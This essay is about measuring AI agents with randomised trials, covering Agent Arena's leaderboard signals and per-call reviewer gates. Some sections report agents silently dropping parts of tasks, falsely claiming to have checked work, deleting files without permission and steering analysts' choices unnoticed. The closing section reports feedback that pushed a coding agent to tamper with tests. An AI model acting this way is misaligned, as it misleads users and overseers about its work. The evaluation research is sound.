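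This fault can greatly inflate the apparent benefit of an improvement. Xu, Qiao and colleagues refined their personas with rules about how particular situations affect a viewer. The refinement raised the score by 4.5 points with resets and by 41.7 points against the fixed recording, mostly because the starting score there was so low.

Resetting the history is good for testing whether a simulator predicts the next action, but it can't show an intervention's later effects, because each reset erases them. To study those effects, the researchers simulated the streamer and all the viewers together, so that everyone could respond. Without any warning, 18.2% of viewers took a risky step, compared with 18.5% after a standard warning. When the warning took account of the viewer's persona and current levels of interest, trust, desire and fatigue, the figure fell to 8.6%.

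The simulation supplied those levels directly, but a real platform would have to guess them. User drift could also explain part of the reduction. A warning that addresses a viewer's doubts implies that the viewer has them, so the model may then simulate a more sceptical person than the one who started watching.

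## The case for live randomised trials

A retailer can test its $50 refund limit on real customers by flipping a coin at the start of each session to decide whether the limit applies. Everything that happens afterwards counts towards the result, including split refunds, arguments with customers and angry phone calls to the staff, so the retailer doesn't need to model how anyone would react.

Random assignment also removes the bias that made reviewed and unreviewed runs hard to compare, so the difference in average outcomes between the two randomised groups estimates the limit's effect.

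Users can change their behaviour a lot in response to an agent. After an agent's first reply, half of the users on Arena took back some control over the work, and 22% handed over more. Some models with low list prices were also expensive in practice on Arena, partly because users needed more turns to get what they wanted. A company that used its old logs to estimate the cost of switching models would miss those extra turns.

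### What to randomise, and against what

A trial gets more comparisons from the same traffic when it randomises smaller units. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, randomised single programming tasks in two trials of developers' productivity (METR, 2026). Each developer did some tasks with AI and others without it, so differences in skill between developers mattered less. Arena randomises whole sessions, which may contain several tasks.

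Randomising small units, such as single sessions, is a problem when one unit affects another. A customer who meets the refund limit on Monday may come back on Tuesday and ask for $40 twice, even if Tuesday's session has no limit. Randomising by user keeps each customer under one rule. Anthropic is running a trial randomised this way, in which researchers get access to Claude Code. If colleagues share a codebase or a reviewer, a company may have to randomise whole teams. If all customers draw on the same stock, it may have to switch the rule on and off for blocks of time.

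The control condition determines what the estimate means. A retailer deciding whether to introduce a gate should compare the gated system with its current one. If it wants to know whether the gate's refusals help, it can also run the gate in the control group but only record the decisions without enforcing them, so that both groups wait equally long for the monitoring model. The reporting checklist in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a 2026 review of evaluations of agents' tools and skills, includes what each group sees. For a gate, that should cover whether the agent's instructions mention it.

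### Measuring the outcome

The outcome has to mean the same thing in both groups. METR measured how long developers took to finish a task, but some developers said they worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to say how long the task had taken. Others said the finished work differed in code quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, which a comparison of hours alone misses.

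The analysis should also keep every session in the group it was randomly assigned to. Comparing only the sessions in which the gate fired with all the control sessions would bring back the bias that randomisation removed, because the gate fires on risky requests. Dropping the sessions that customers abandoned can bias the comparison too, because the refund limit may be why they left.

### How many runs a trial needs

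Suppose that 5% of the retailer's runs cause harm and it hopes that a gate will reduce this to 4%. The usual formula for the number of runs in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates without and with the gate. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The squared sum (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. The bracket is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0859, and the squared difference (p₁ − p₂)² is 0.01² = 0.0001. The retailer therefore needs about 6,740 runs per group, or 13,480 in total.

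| Harm rate without the gate | Harm rate with the gate | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,740 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 28,400 |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 70,300 |

If the expected reduction in harm is half as large, a trial needs roughly four times as many runs to detect it. If harm is ten times rarer, detecting the same proportional reduction takes about ten times as many runs.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, which is rarely true if the retailer randomises by customer. Some customers always make difficult requests, so the retailer learns less from ten sessions with one customer than from one session with each of ten customers. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per customer and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same customer. With ten sessions per customer and a correlation of 0.05, the factor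 is 1.45, so each group needs about 9,800 sessions from 980 customers.

A gate that seldom fires makes a trial inefficient, since most runs are the same in both groups. The retailer can save runs by assigning each run to a group only when the gate would first fire. Say the gate would fire in 10% of runs and reduces the harm rate in those runs from 30% to 20%, which lowers the overall rate by one point. The formula now gives 290 runs per group, counting only runs in which the gate would fire. Finding that many would take about 5,800 runs in total, less than half as many as before. This method misses any effect the gate has before it fires.

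### Stopping early and registering in advance

A company that tests an intervention on customers needs a rule for ending the trial if the intervention does damage. Repeating an ordinary significance test every week would raise too many false alarms. If the company checks five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%.

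One simple remedy is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the five checks, which means requiring stronger evidence at each. With a harm rate of 5%, each group should have about 50 harmful runs in its first 1,000. The retailer could stop the trial at the first check if the group with the gate has at least 23 more harmful runs than the control group, which has about a 1% chance of happening if the gate has no effect. A single case of severe harm, such as the loss of a customer database, should halt the trial until someone has found the cause.

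The company should write down these rules, the unit, the control condition, the main outcome and the sample size before it sees any results. If an intervention has no effect, testing five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level still gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The company can run further analyses after registering its plan, but readers will be able to see which ones came later.

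### What a trial costs and whom it exposes

In the trial with 6,740 runs per group, the retailer should expect about 337 harmful runs without the gate and 270 with it, or 607 in total. Using the gate on every run would prevent about 67 of these, but the retailer learns that the gate works only from the trial. With neither the trial nor the gate, it would expect about 674 harmful runs.

The objection is stronger when the intervention loosens a safeguard, because the trial then adds to the harm customers suffer. The retailer can reduce this risk by screening candidate interventions with replay and re-runs, starting the trial with 1% of sessions, and capping how much an agent can refund.

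Most trials are too small to detect changes in very rare harms. To detect a halving of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 runs, a company would need about 4.7 million runs per group. Even if no harm occurs in 6,740 runs, the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,250, at the 95% confidence level.

A company can instead count something more common that leads to the harm, such as attempts to send customer data to an outside server. This works only if preventing the attempts also prevents the harm. A gate might stop thousands of attempts that would have failed anyway and still let through one that succeeds.

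Engineering work and disruption are harder to avoid, but they are much smaller problems for a platform that already has the users and can assign them to trial groups automatically.

### Agent Arena

Arena launched such a system, Agent Arena, in June 2026. People bring their own work to it, mostly coding, research, planning and making documents or images, and the platform picks the agent's components at random for each session. So far it has evaluated only one component, the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. The method can also randomise the tools, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the surrounding software.

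In one week around the launch, Arena recorded 128,244 sessions with 160,480 tasks and about 2 million tool calls. An equal split among the 18 models on the first leaderboard would have given each model about 7,100 sessions, slightly more than each group needs in the 5%-to-4% example. By August 13, Arena had data from 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models.

With so many models, there is no obvious control group. Arena compares each one with a baseline mix, Q, which is normally an equal share of every model. The effect of setting component k to option t is

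τ(k → t) = E_Q[Y(T_k = t) − Y]

T is the set of components in a session, Y is the session's outcome, and Y(T_k = t) is what that outcome would have been with option t for component k. Because the platform chooses components at random and independently of one another, the average effect of option t relative to the whole mix equals the average outcome of sessions with option t minus the average outcome of all sessions. If the platform had always given the strongest model the best tools, nobody could have separated the model's effect from that of the tools.

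Arena doesn't have to give every model equally many sessions, since it can correct for unequal shares with weights:

τ̂(k → t) = Σ_{i: T_ik = t} w_i Y_i / Σ_{i: T_ik = t} w_i − Σ_i w_i Y_i / Σ_i w_i

w_i = Π_k q_k(T_ik) / p_ik(T_ik)

The first fraction covers only the sessions with option t, and the second covers all sessions. The weight of session i is the probability of its components under the baseline mix, divided by their probability when the platform drew them. Statisticians call the estimator self-normalised because it divides by the sum of the weights. With one component, the weight is a single ratio, so it can't grow as it does in long runs.

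In this invented example, the platform assigned model A three times as often as the other two:

| Model | Sessions | Successes | Weight per session | Total weight | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 420 (70%) | 0.56 | 333 | +10 points |
| B | 200 | 120 (60%) | 1.67 | 333 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 100 (50%) | 1.67 | 333 | −10 points |

The raw success rate is 64%, but the weighted average, which counts the three models equally, is 60%. If a fourth model with a success rate of 80% were added, the weighted average would rise to 65% and A's effect would fall to +5 points, although A had not changed.

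This makes scores from different dates hard to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its high setting, led the first leaderboard in June at +10.7%. In August the same model and setting scored +7.73%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led at +12.19%. Stronger competing models in the baseline probably explain much of the drop, though the users' tasks may also have changed. The gap between two models on the same leaderboard doesn't depend on the baseline in this way.

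New models are also hard to compare with older ones. A model that joined in August has no sessions from June, so a simple average would compare its August tasks with everyone else's tasks from the whole summer. Arena therefore gives recent sessions extra weight, which keeps the leaderboard current but discards information. If the weight of a session halved every week, for example, the whole history would provide only about as much information as three weeks of equally weighted data.

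### What users' reactions can show

At launch, Arena calculated a separate effect for each of five signals and averaged them for the main leaderboard:

- *Confirmed success* is the last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task.
- *Praise vs. complaint* counts a task as a success if explicit praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages.
- *Steerability* is whether the agent, when corrected, makes a change that the user accepts.
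- *Bash recovery* is the number of further commands an agent needs after its own mistake causes an error, with a penalty for giving up.
- *Tool hallucination* marks a task as a failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist.

Users can judge well whether a document suits its purpose or a correction fixed the problem, and benchmarks seldom capture either. But most users don't check everything. Arena found that agents silently dropped a part of the task in 8% of requests with several explicit parts. A user who doesn't notice may still click "approve", so a model whose omissions are hard to notice could score better than one that reports them.

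These signals can miss harm in the same way. A user who believes an agent's false claim to have checked something has no reason to complain. In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, which covers false claims of this kind and other failures, such as deleting files without permission.

Whether users click a feedback button depends on the agent. Suppose two models each satisfy 70% of users, and 10% of satisfied users click "approve". If 10% of the first model's dissatisfied users click "disapprove", its measured success rate, the share of clicks that are "approve", is 70%. If only 5% of the second model's dissatisfied users click, perhaps because more of them just leave, its measured rate is 82%. Randomising the sessions doesn't prevent this error, because it arises after the assignment.

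Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a similar flaw in two of the original signals. One of these, steerability, covered only turns after a user had corrected the agent, so a model got no credit for being right the first time. If one model makes mistakes in 10% of sessions and fixes half of them, while another makes mistakes in 40% and fixes three quarters, the second scores higher, 75% against 50%. Yet it leaves mistakes unfixed in 10% of sessions, compared with 5% for the first. Because the models' behaviour determined which turns counted, the comparison was no longer between random groups. On September 30, 2026, Arena changed steerability to include every turn it could judge.

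Bash recovery likewise ignored sessions without errors. On October 12, Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. The new measure is better, but an agent can still lower its failure rate by running many trivial commands. The measure also relies on a language model to decide which commands failed. In September 2026, Arena reported that language-model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. Spotting a failed command is a more factual task than choosing between responses, but a company that scores a trial with a model should still check a sample by hand. On November 18, Arena announced another revision of its signals and a new Agent Arena Index.

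### Analysts who followed a coin flip

A trial can also measure an influence that users don't notice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports one such trial in full, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises it. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

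*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a task with four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One decision was whether to measure a farm's output per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know that its preference had been assigned.

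The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions, when 50% would have meant no influence. The agent's preference therefore changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. A trial with 50 people can detect an effect that large, whereas Arena needs thousands of sessions to distinguish models that differ by a point or two.

An ordinary log could not have shown how much the agent influenced analysts' choices. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that an agent with no assigned preference picked the same five options, including the final recommendation, in 91% of runs. If nearly every analyst gets the same advice, nobody can tell those who followed it from those who would have made the same choice alone. The trial varied the advice by assigning the agent's preference with coin flips.

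Asking the analysts would not have revealed the agent's influence either. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Clicks and praise on a platform like Arena would therefore be a poor test of whether an agent steers its users, because satisfied users may not know that the agent shaped the result.

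The effect on the final recommendation is much less certain. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, against 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the estimated effect was 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. Without adjustment for the analysts' characteristics, the p-value was 0.037, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. Both p-values are one-sided, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided kind. By the formula above, a trial would need about 116 analysts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 54% and 36%.

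The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This could matter for the result on the final recommendation, which depends on the choice of analysis, but hardly for a difference of 72 points. A bigger limitation is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. The trial compares two opposite preferences, so it doesn't show how far analysts would follow an agent without such instructions, or how they would have decided alone.

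Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without an agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the agent users. A standard test on the error counts gives a p-value below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Mediafax notes that the analysts who worked without an agent had less experience on average, which could account for both differences. The comparison therefore doesn't support a causal claim about the agent's effect on speed or accuracy, even though the same study includes a well-randomised comparison.

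### When participants select themselves

People can also undermine randomisation by deciding what enters the trial. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

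METR considers the second result unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

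Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30 of the same length. The average saving is 22%, but if developers leave the 30 tasks out of the trial, even perfect randomisation will produce an estimate of 10%, which is correct only for the tasks included. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much of the speedup such selection could hide. Under assumptions chosen to favour large effects, its adjusted estimate was a 20% speedup, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole.

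Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This separate problem makes the two groups of tasks less comparable. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it is.

A company that randomises all sessions on its own platform avoids self-selection at first, since nobody has to volunteer. Self-selection may return later if customers who dislike a strict gate take their riskier requests to another service. The remaining sessions would then make the gate look safer than it is. Arena's estimates likewise apply to the people who choose to use Arena and the work they are willing to bring there.

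METR has proposed several changes. More developers might accept working without AI if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join and that the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

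## Randomising interventions inside a run

Suppose the retailer has a reviewer check every tool call in a random half of its runs, and the success rate in that half is 5 points higher. The trial shows that review helps overall, but not which checks help. Checking cancellations might account for the whole gain while checking customer lookups has no effect, or review might help at one step and do harm at another. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because in each run the reviewer checked either every call or none.

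Ordinary logs don't show the right step for an intervention either. *Learn then Bet* (2026) learns rules for when to intervene. It labels each run as needing an intervention or not, based on how the run went without one. These labels can help predict failure, but they don't show that a reviewer would have caught the mistake. The damage can also begin well before it becomes visible. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step with almost no direct effect on the outcome can still have a large total effect by changing what a later step does. For example, a lookup that finds the wrong customer changes no records, but the agent may then cancel the wrong person's order.

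Flipping a coin at each call gives the retailer data on every kind of call at once. Running a separate trial for each kind would require 16 treatment groups and a control group for an agent with 16 tools.

### A coin flip at every decision

This design comes from mobile health. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for apps that prompt people during the day. Its example is HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks or breaks from sitting to people who get little exercise. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomises whether to send a suggestion, which makes up to 210 randomisations per person. If the person is driving or already walking, the app skips the randomisation and sends nothing.

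The main outcome is the number of steps in the following hour, so every decision has its own outcome. This means the trial needs few participants. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation), even if people were available for only half of the suggestions.

Sawarni and colleagues applied the design to agents. Each time the agent reaches an eligible decision, such as a proposed tool call, their software does the following:

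1. It freezes the proposed call and records everything that has happened in the run so far.
2. It flips a coin to decide whether the call goes to a reviewer or straight to execution.
3. It lets the agent continue to the next eligible decision, where it flips the coin again.
4. At the end of the run, it records the outcome.

The agent reacts to each review as it happens, so nobody has to restore a saved state or guess how the run would have continued. The method also works with a model available only through an API, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

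However, part of the efficiency is lost in the move from phones to agents, because a run with ten tool calls has ten coin flips but only one final result. The extra flips let researchers study more questions with the same runs, but they don't add outcomes. In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian (2025) used HeartSteps data to estimate how a single suggestion changed participants' average daily step count in the last week of the study. The data included 6,475 decision points from the first five weeks, but only 37 participants and therefore 37 final outcomes. The estimate was 69 extra steps, with a 95% confidence interval of −107 to 245. For the first suggestion in the study it was 344 extra steps (−74 to 761), and the estimated effect shrank for later ones. Qian takes this as a sign that early prompts matter more for forming habits, but the interval for the downward trend also includes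 zero.

### Three effects of the same review

The effect of reviewing one call depends on what happens at later calls, so its definition has to include a rule for them. Sawarni and colleagues write the effect at a given point in a run as

b(h; π) = E[Y_t(1; π) − Y_t(0; π) | H_t = h]

Here H_t is the history of the run up to decision t, including the proposed call. Y_t(1; π) and Y_t(0; π) are the outcomes if a reviewer does or does not check this call, respectively, and the rule π determines which later calls are reviewed. Statisticians call b a blip effect.

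For a group of decisions G, such as all proposed cancellations, the average effect is

τ(G; π) = E_g[sum of b(H_t; π) over the decisions in G] / E_g[number of decisions in G]

where E_g is the average over runs under the coin-flipping rule g. The three quantities that Sawarni and colleagues estimate are:

- τ(G; g), the effect of one review when the coin goes on deciding about later calls.
- τ(G; 0), the effect of one review when no later call gets one.
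- Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π_0), the gain from reviewing every call in G and no others, compared with never reviewing. V(π) is the success rate when the rule π governs the whole run.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Each run has two calls, an order lookup and then a cancellation, and both reviews can catch the same mistake.

| Lookup | Cancellation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Unreviewed | 50% |
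| Reviewed | Unreviewed | 70% |
| Unreviewed | Reviewed | 80% |
| Reviewed | Reviewed | 80% |

Reviewing the lookup raises success by 10 points (from 65% to 75%) if a fair coin decides whether the cancellation is reviewed, and by 20 points (from 50% to 70%) if the cancellation is not reviewed. Reviewing the cancellation adds 30 points after an unreviewed lookup and 10 after a reviewed one, an average of 20, and no later call can change that. For a group that contains both calls, τ(G; g) is therefore 15 points and τ(G; 0) is 20. Reviewing everything gains 80% − 50% = 30 points.

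A company choosing a standing rule needs the last of these figures. Adding up the effects of single reviews with none to follow gives the wrong total, 20 + 20 = 40 instead of 30. The effects with random later reviews, 10 and 20, do add up to 30, but only because the coin is fair and every run has exactly two calls. The same problem affected Liu and colleagues' controller, which chose each action by its separate effect and then performed worse over whole tasks.

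A rule can gain nothing even where single interventions have an effect. Sawarni and colleagues looked at decisions in their coding experiment where the agent had already received adversarial feedback. A rule that sends such feedback only to agents that have received it before never sends any, so its gain is zero by definition.

### The coin's probability is part of the answer

If the coin in the example sent only 10% of calls to review, the effect of reviewing the lookup, with later reviews still random, would be 18 points instead of 10. The agent and the reviewer would be the same, but the effect would be larger because fewer runs would get a second chance to catch the mistake.

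The sign of an effect can change too. *Discussion of 'Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health'* (Guo, Richardson and Robins, 2021) gives an example with two treatments in a row and a bad outcome that occurs 25% of the time without the later treatment. The later treatment lowers this rate to 9% for people who did not get the earlier one, but raises it to 68% for people who did. If the earlier treatment is randomly assigned 10% of the time, the later one appears to lower the rate from 25% to 15%. If the earlier treatment is assigned 50% of the time, the later one appears to raise the rate to 39%. Researchers who saw a good result in a pilot that rarely treated people might start treating more often, and then find that the treatment does harm.

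Schedules often differ slightly. Klasnja and colleagues planned to send HeartSteps suggestions 40% of the time, but Qian reports that the trial sent them 60% of the time. If people tire of prompts, the same prompt would have different effects under the two schedules.

In Guo and colleagues' example, estimating the later treatment's effect separately for people with and without the earlier one removes the problem. But when a run is long, splitting the data by everything that happened before leaves very few cases in each group. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defends the average effect partly because it takes fewer participants to detect. The paper also argues that the average approximates the effect in real use and can be used to improve the current schedule. This defence is good when the trial's schedule resembles the one people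 will get afterwards, but weaker for an agent trial that sends half of all calls to review when the company intends to review 5%.

### The estimate that needs only the coin flips

The effect of a review with random later reviews is the easiest to estimate, because later reviews were random in the data too. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same kind is enough. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise in this comparison with a method called augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), which combines the known probabilities with a model that predicts outcomes:

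1. Divide the runs into five parts, keeping all the calls from a run together.
2. Train a model on four parts to predict the outcome from the history at a call, both with a review (m₁) and without one (m₀).
3. For each call in the remaining part, calculate the score D below.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then average D over the calls in the group.

D = m₁ − m₀ + (A / e) × (Y − m₁) − ((1 − A) / (1 − e)) × (Y − m₀)

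A is 1 if the call went to review and 0 if not, e is the probability of review, and Y is the outcome of the run. The difference m₁ − m₀ is the effect the model predicts, and the rest of the formula corrects that prediction using the observed outcome.

An inaccurate model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Suppose the model predicts 70% success with a review and 60% without, but the true rates are 80% and 60%. If a fair coin decides which calls are reviewed, D averages 0.1 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.3 over the reviewed calls and 0.1 − 2 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0.1 over the unreviewed ones. The overall average is 0.2, the true effect, even though the model predicted 0.1.

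Each score involves only the coin flip at the current call, so its weight is 2 however long the run is, whereas weights grow very large when an analyst reweights whole runs. The confidence intervals treat runs, not calls, as the independent units because all the calls in a run share one outcome.

### Removing later reviews from the end backwards

The effect of reviewing the current call and none after it is harder to estimate, because few runs in the data look like that. If ten more calls follow and a fair coin decides whether each is reviewed, all ten go unreviewed in one run out of 1,024 on average. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that over long runs one can evaluate only rules similar to the one that collected the data, unless the process has the same dynamics throughout and each step depends only on the current state.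 Sawarni and colleagues don't assume this of agents, whose behaviour can depend on the whole conversation.

An ordinary regression of success on the reviews in each run would also be biased. Runs that are going badly tend to have more tool calls and therefore more reviews, which makes reviews look harmful. Adjusting for the number of calls introduces another bias, because an early review may help by reducing the number of later calls. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) describes the same problem for a drug against anaemia in dialysis patients. Sicker patients are more anaemic and get higher doses, so the drug looks bad in doctors' data unless the analyst adjusts for anaemia. But earlier doses reduce anaemia, so adjusting for it hides some of their benefit.

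Structural nested mean models, which the statistician James Robins developed, avoid this by modelling the effect of each treatment given the history before it. The estimation method, called g-estimation, then works backwards. Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, describe it as peeling effects off the outcome:

1. Estimate the effect of reviews in the last phase of the run.
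2. Subtract the estimated effect of each of those reviews from the outcome of the run in which it took place.
3. Use the corrected outcomes to estimate the effect of reviews in the phase before.
4. Continue to the start of the run.

In the two-call example, the analyst starts with the cancellation and finds that reviewing it adds 30 points after an unreviewed lookup and 10 after a reviewed one. The analyst then subtracts these amounts from the runs with a reviewed cancellation, which gives 80 − 30 = 50% after an unreviewed lookup and 80 − 10 = 70% after a reviewed one. All runs with an unreviewed lookup now average 50%, and all runs with a reviewed lookup average 70%. The 20-point difference is the correct effect of reviewing the lookup when the cancellation is not reviewed.

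The success rate under a whole rule comes from a similar correction:

V(π) = E_g[Y + Σ_t (π(H_t) − A_t) × b(H_t; π)]

Here π(H_t) is 1 if the rule would review the call and 0 if not. The formula adds the effect of each review that would happen under the rule but didn't happen under the coin flip, and subtracts the effect of each review that happened under the coin flip but wouldn't happen under the rule. For example, runs with no reviews succeed 50% of the time. To correct that rate for a rule that reviews every call, the formula adds nothing for the lookup, because reviewing it has no effect when a review of the cancellation follows, and 30 points for the cancellation, which gives 80%. Each rule needs its own estimated effects, because the effect of reviewing the lookup depends on which later calls the rule reviews.

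### Where the backward method needs a correct model

The AIPW estimate relies only on the coin flips, but the other two quantities also require the model of the effects to have the right form. In the example, suppose the analyst assumes that reviewing a cancellation always has the same effect, and so subtracts the average effect of 20 points from every run with a reviewed cancellation. Runs with an unreviewed lookup then average 55%, and those with a reviewed lookup average 65%. The estimated effect of reviewing the lookup is therefore 10 points, half the true figure, and more data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

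For the retail agent, Sawarni and colleagues assumed that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of 24 features of the history. Sixteen of these record which tools the agent proposed. The others include whether an earlier call returned an error and whether an earlier review changed a proposal. The weights differ between four phases, which are separated by three events: the agent identifying the customer, first reading an order or product record, and first changing a record. Each rule under study therefore has up to 96 weights. When several calls fall within the same phase, the method solves for their effects together.

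The researchers chose these features by hand, and some are crude. One records whether the agent is proposing a change after the customer has confirmed. The software detects confirmation by searching earlier messages for "yes", "confirm", "go ahead" or "proceed", so it counts "don't proceed" as confirmation but misses "sure".

The model's estimate of the effect with random later reviews nearly matched AIPW's. This agreement does little to support the model's estimates of the other two quantities. Sawarni and colleagues explain that, with a constant coin probability, the two methods should give similar averages for this effect even if the model is wrong. They also warn that agreement here wouldn't establish that the model is right when later reviews follow a different rule.

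Effects are also harder to estimate in long runs. Lewis and Syrgkanis show that the estimation error can grow exponentially with the number of treatments if early random choices strongly influence all later ones, and more slowly if that influence fades. With independent coin flips, one assignment doesn't determine the next, but a review can still change how many calls follow. Qian considers structural nested models impractical for HeartSteps, which had 210 decisions per person, without assumptions that are unlikely to hold for human behaviour.

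### Retail: checking the estimates against direct runs

In the retail experiment, Sawarni and colleagues ran 114 benchmark tasks and 114 variants of them ten times each, for 2,280 runs per agent. The agents used two small models, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and a language model simulated the customers. The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, was given the store's policy, the conversation and the proposed call, but couldn't query the database.

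With GPT-5 nano, reviews raised the success rate both for calls that only read data and for calls that changed it. Among the read calls, the benefit was clear for identifying customers and fetching order details, but not for looking up products. Because read calls don't change data, reviewing them can only have helped by affecting what the agent did afterwards. Among the calls that changed data, the intervals for the effect were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but included zero for changing payments.

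With Claude Haiku 5.5, the effect across all read calls was close to zero, but the estimate for fetching account details was positive. A trial of reviewing every read call would not have shown this. But the positive estimate may be due to chance, because dividing a null result into enough subgroups will eventually produce one.

In the most informative test, Sawarni and colleagues evaluated nine whole rules for the GPT-5 nano agent, each of which reviews only one kind of call. They estimated each rule's gain from the 2,280 randomised runs, then ran the agent under each rule 456 times and measured the gain directly. Both methods gave a positive gain for all nine rules. The two confidence intervals overlapped for every rule, and the direct estimate fell within the interval from the randomised runs for eight of the nine.

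This is encouraging, because the backward method could have failed badly here. But if about half of the runs succeed and the never-review baseline also had 456 runs, each direct estimate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, so the test could miss an error of several points in the model. The nine positive results are also not independent, because all the gains are measured against the same baseline. If that baseline was low by chance, every gain would be inflated.

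How much computation the method saves depends on the number of rules. Directly testing four rules, with 456 runs for each rule and 456 for the baseline, takes as many runs as the whole randomised experiment. A company with one rule in mind is better off testing it directly. The randomised runs are more useful to a company with many candidate rules, particularly because it can use them to evaluate rules that nobody had thought of when the runs took place.

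### Phone tasks: one promising tool among many

In ToolSandbox, the agent handles contacts, messages, reminders and settings on a simulated phone. The experiment had 3,096 runs per agent and covered 33 tools in 49 overlapping groups. The outcome was a score that gives partial credit for incomplete tasks.

For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls to time and calculation tools raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised it by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). If the larger figure is right, a company could get a good part of the benefit by reviewing only the calls to that tool.

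It may not be right, because Sawarni and colleagues did not correct the intervals for the number of comparisons. If review had no effect anywhere, about two or three of 49 intervals at the 95% level would exclude zero by chance. The timestamp result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, while a simple correction for 49 comparisons would require one below about 0.001. The 6.9-point estimate is also likely to be too high, because the tool was picked for having an estimate that stood out. The researchers recommend using such results to choose what to test in separate trials, with comparisons specified in advance.

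The estimates for whole rules in ToolSandbox are also less reliable because Sawarni and colleagues chose the form of their effect model after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the confidence intervals don't account for that choice.

### Coding: when hostile feedback does most damage

In the ImpossibleBench experiment, a coding agent that used Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at each problem. Half of the runs had tests that contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass them. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether the agent received a neutral note or feedback that encouraged forbidden changes to the tests. The outcome was whether the agent broke the rules by the end of the run. The analysis covered 1,218 runs and left out 18 with no recorded outcome.

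| Situation when the feedback arrived | Increase in rule-breaking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 points | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure, with one attempt left | 9.4 points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of tests passing, but not all | 5.7 points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

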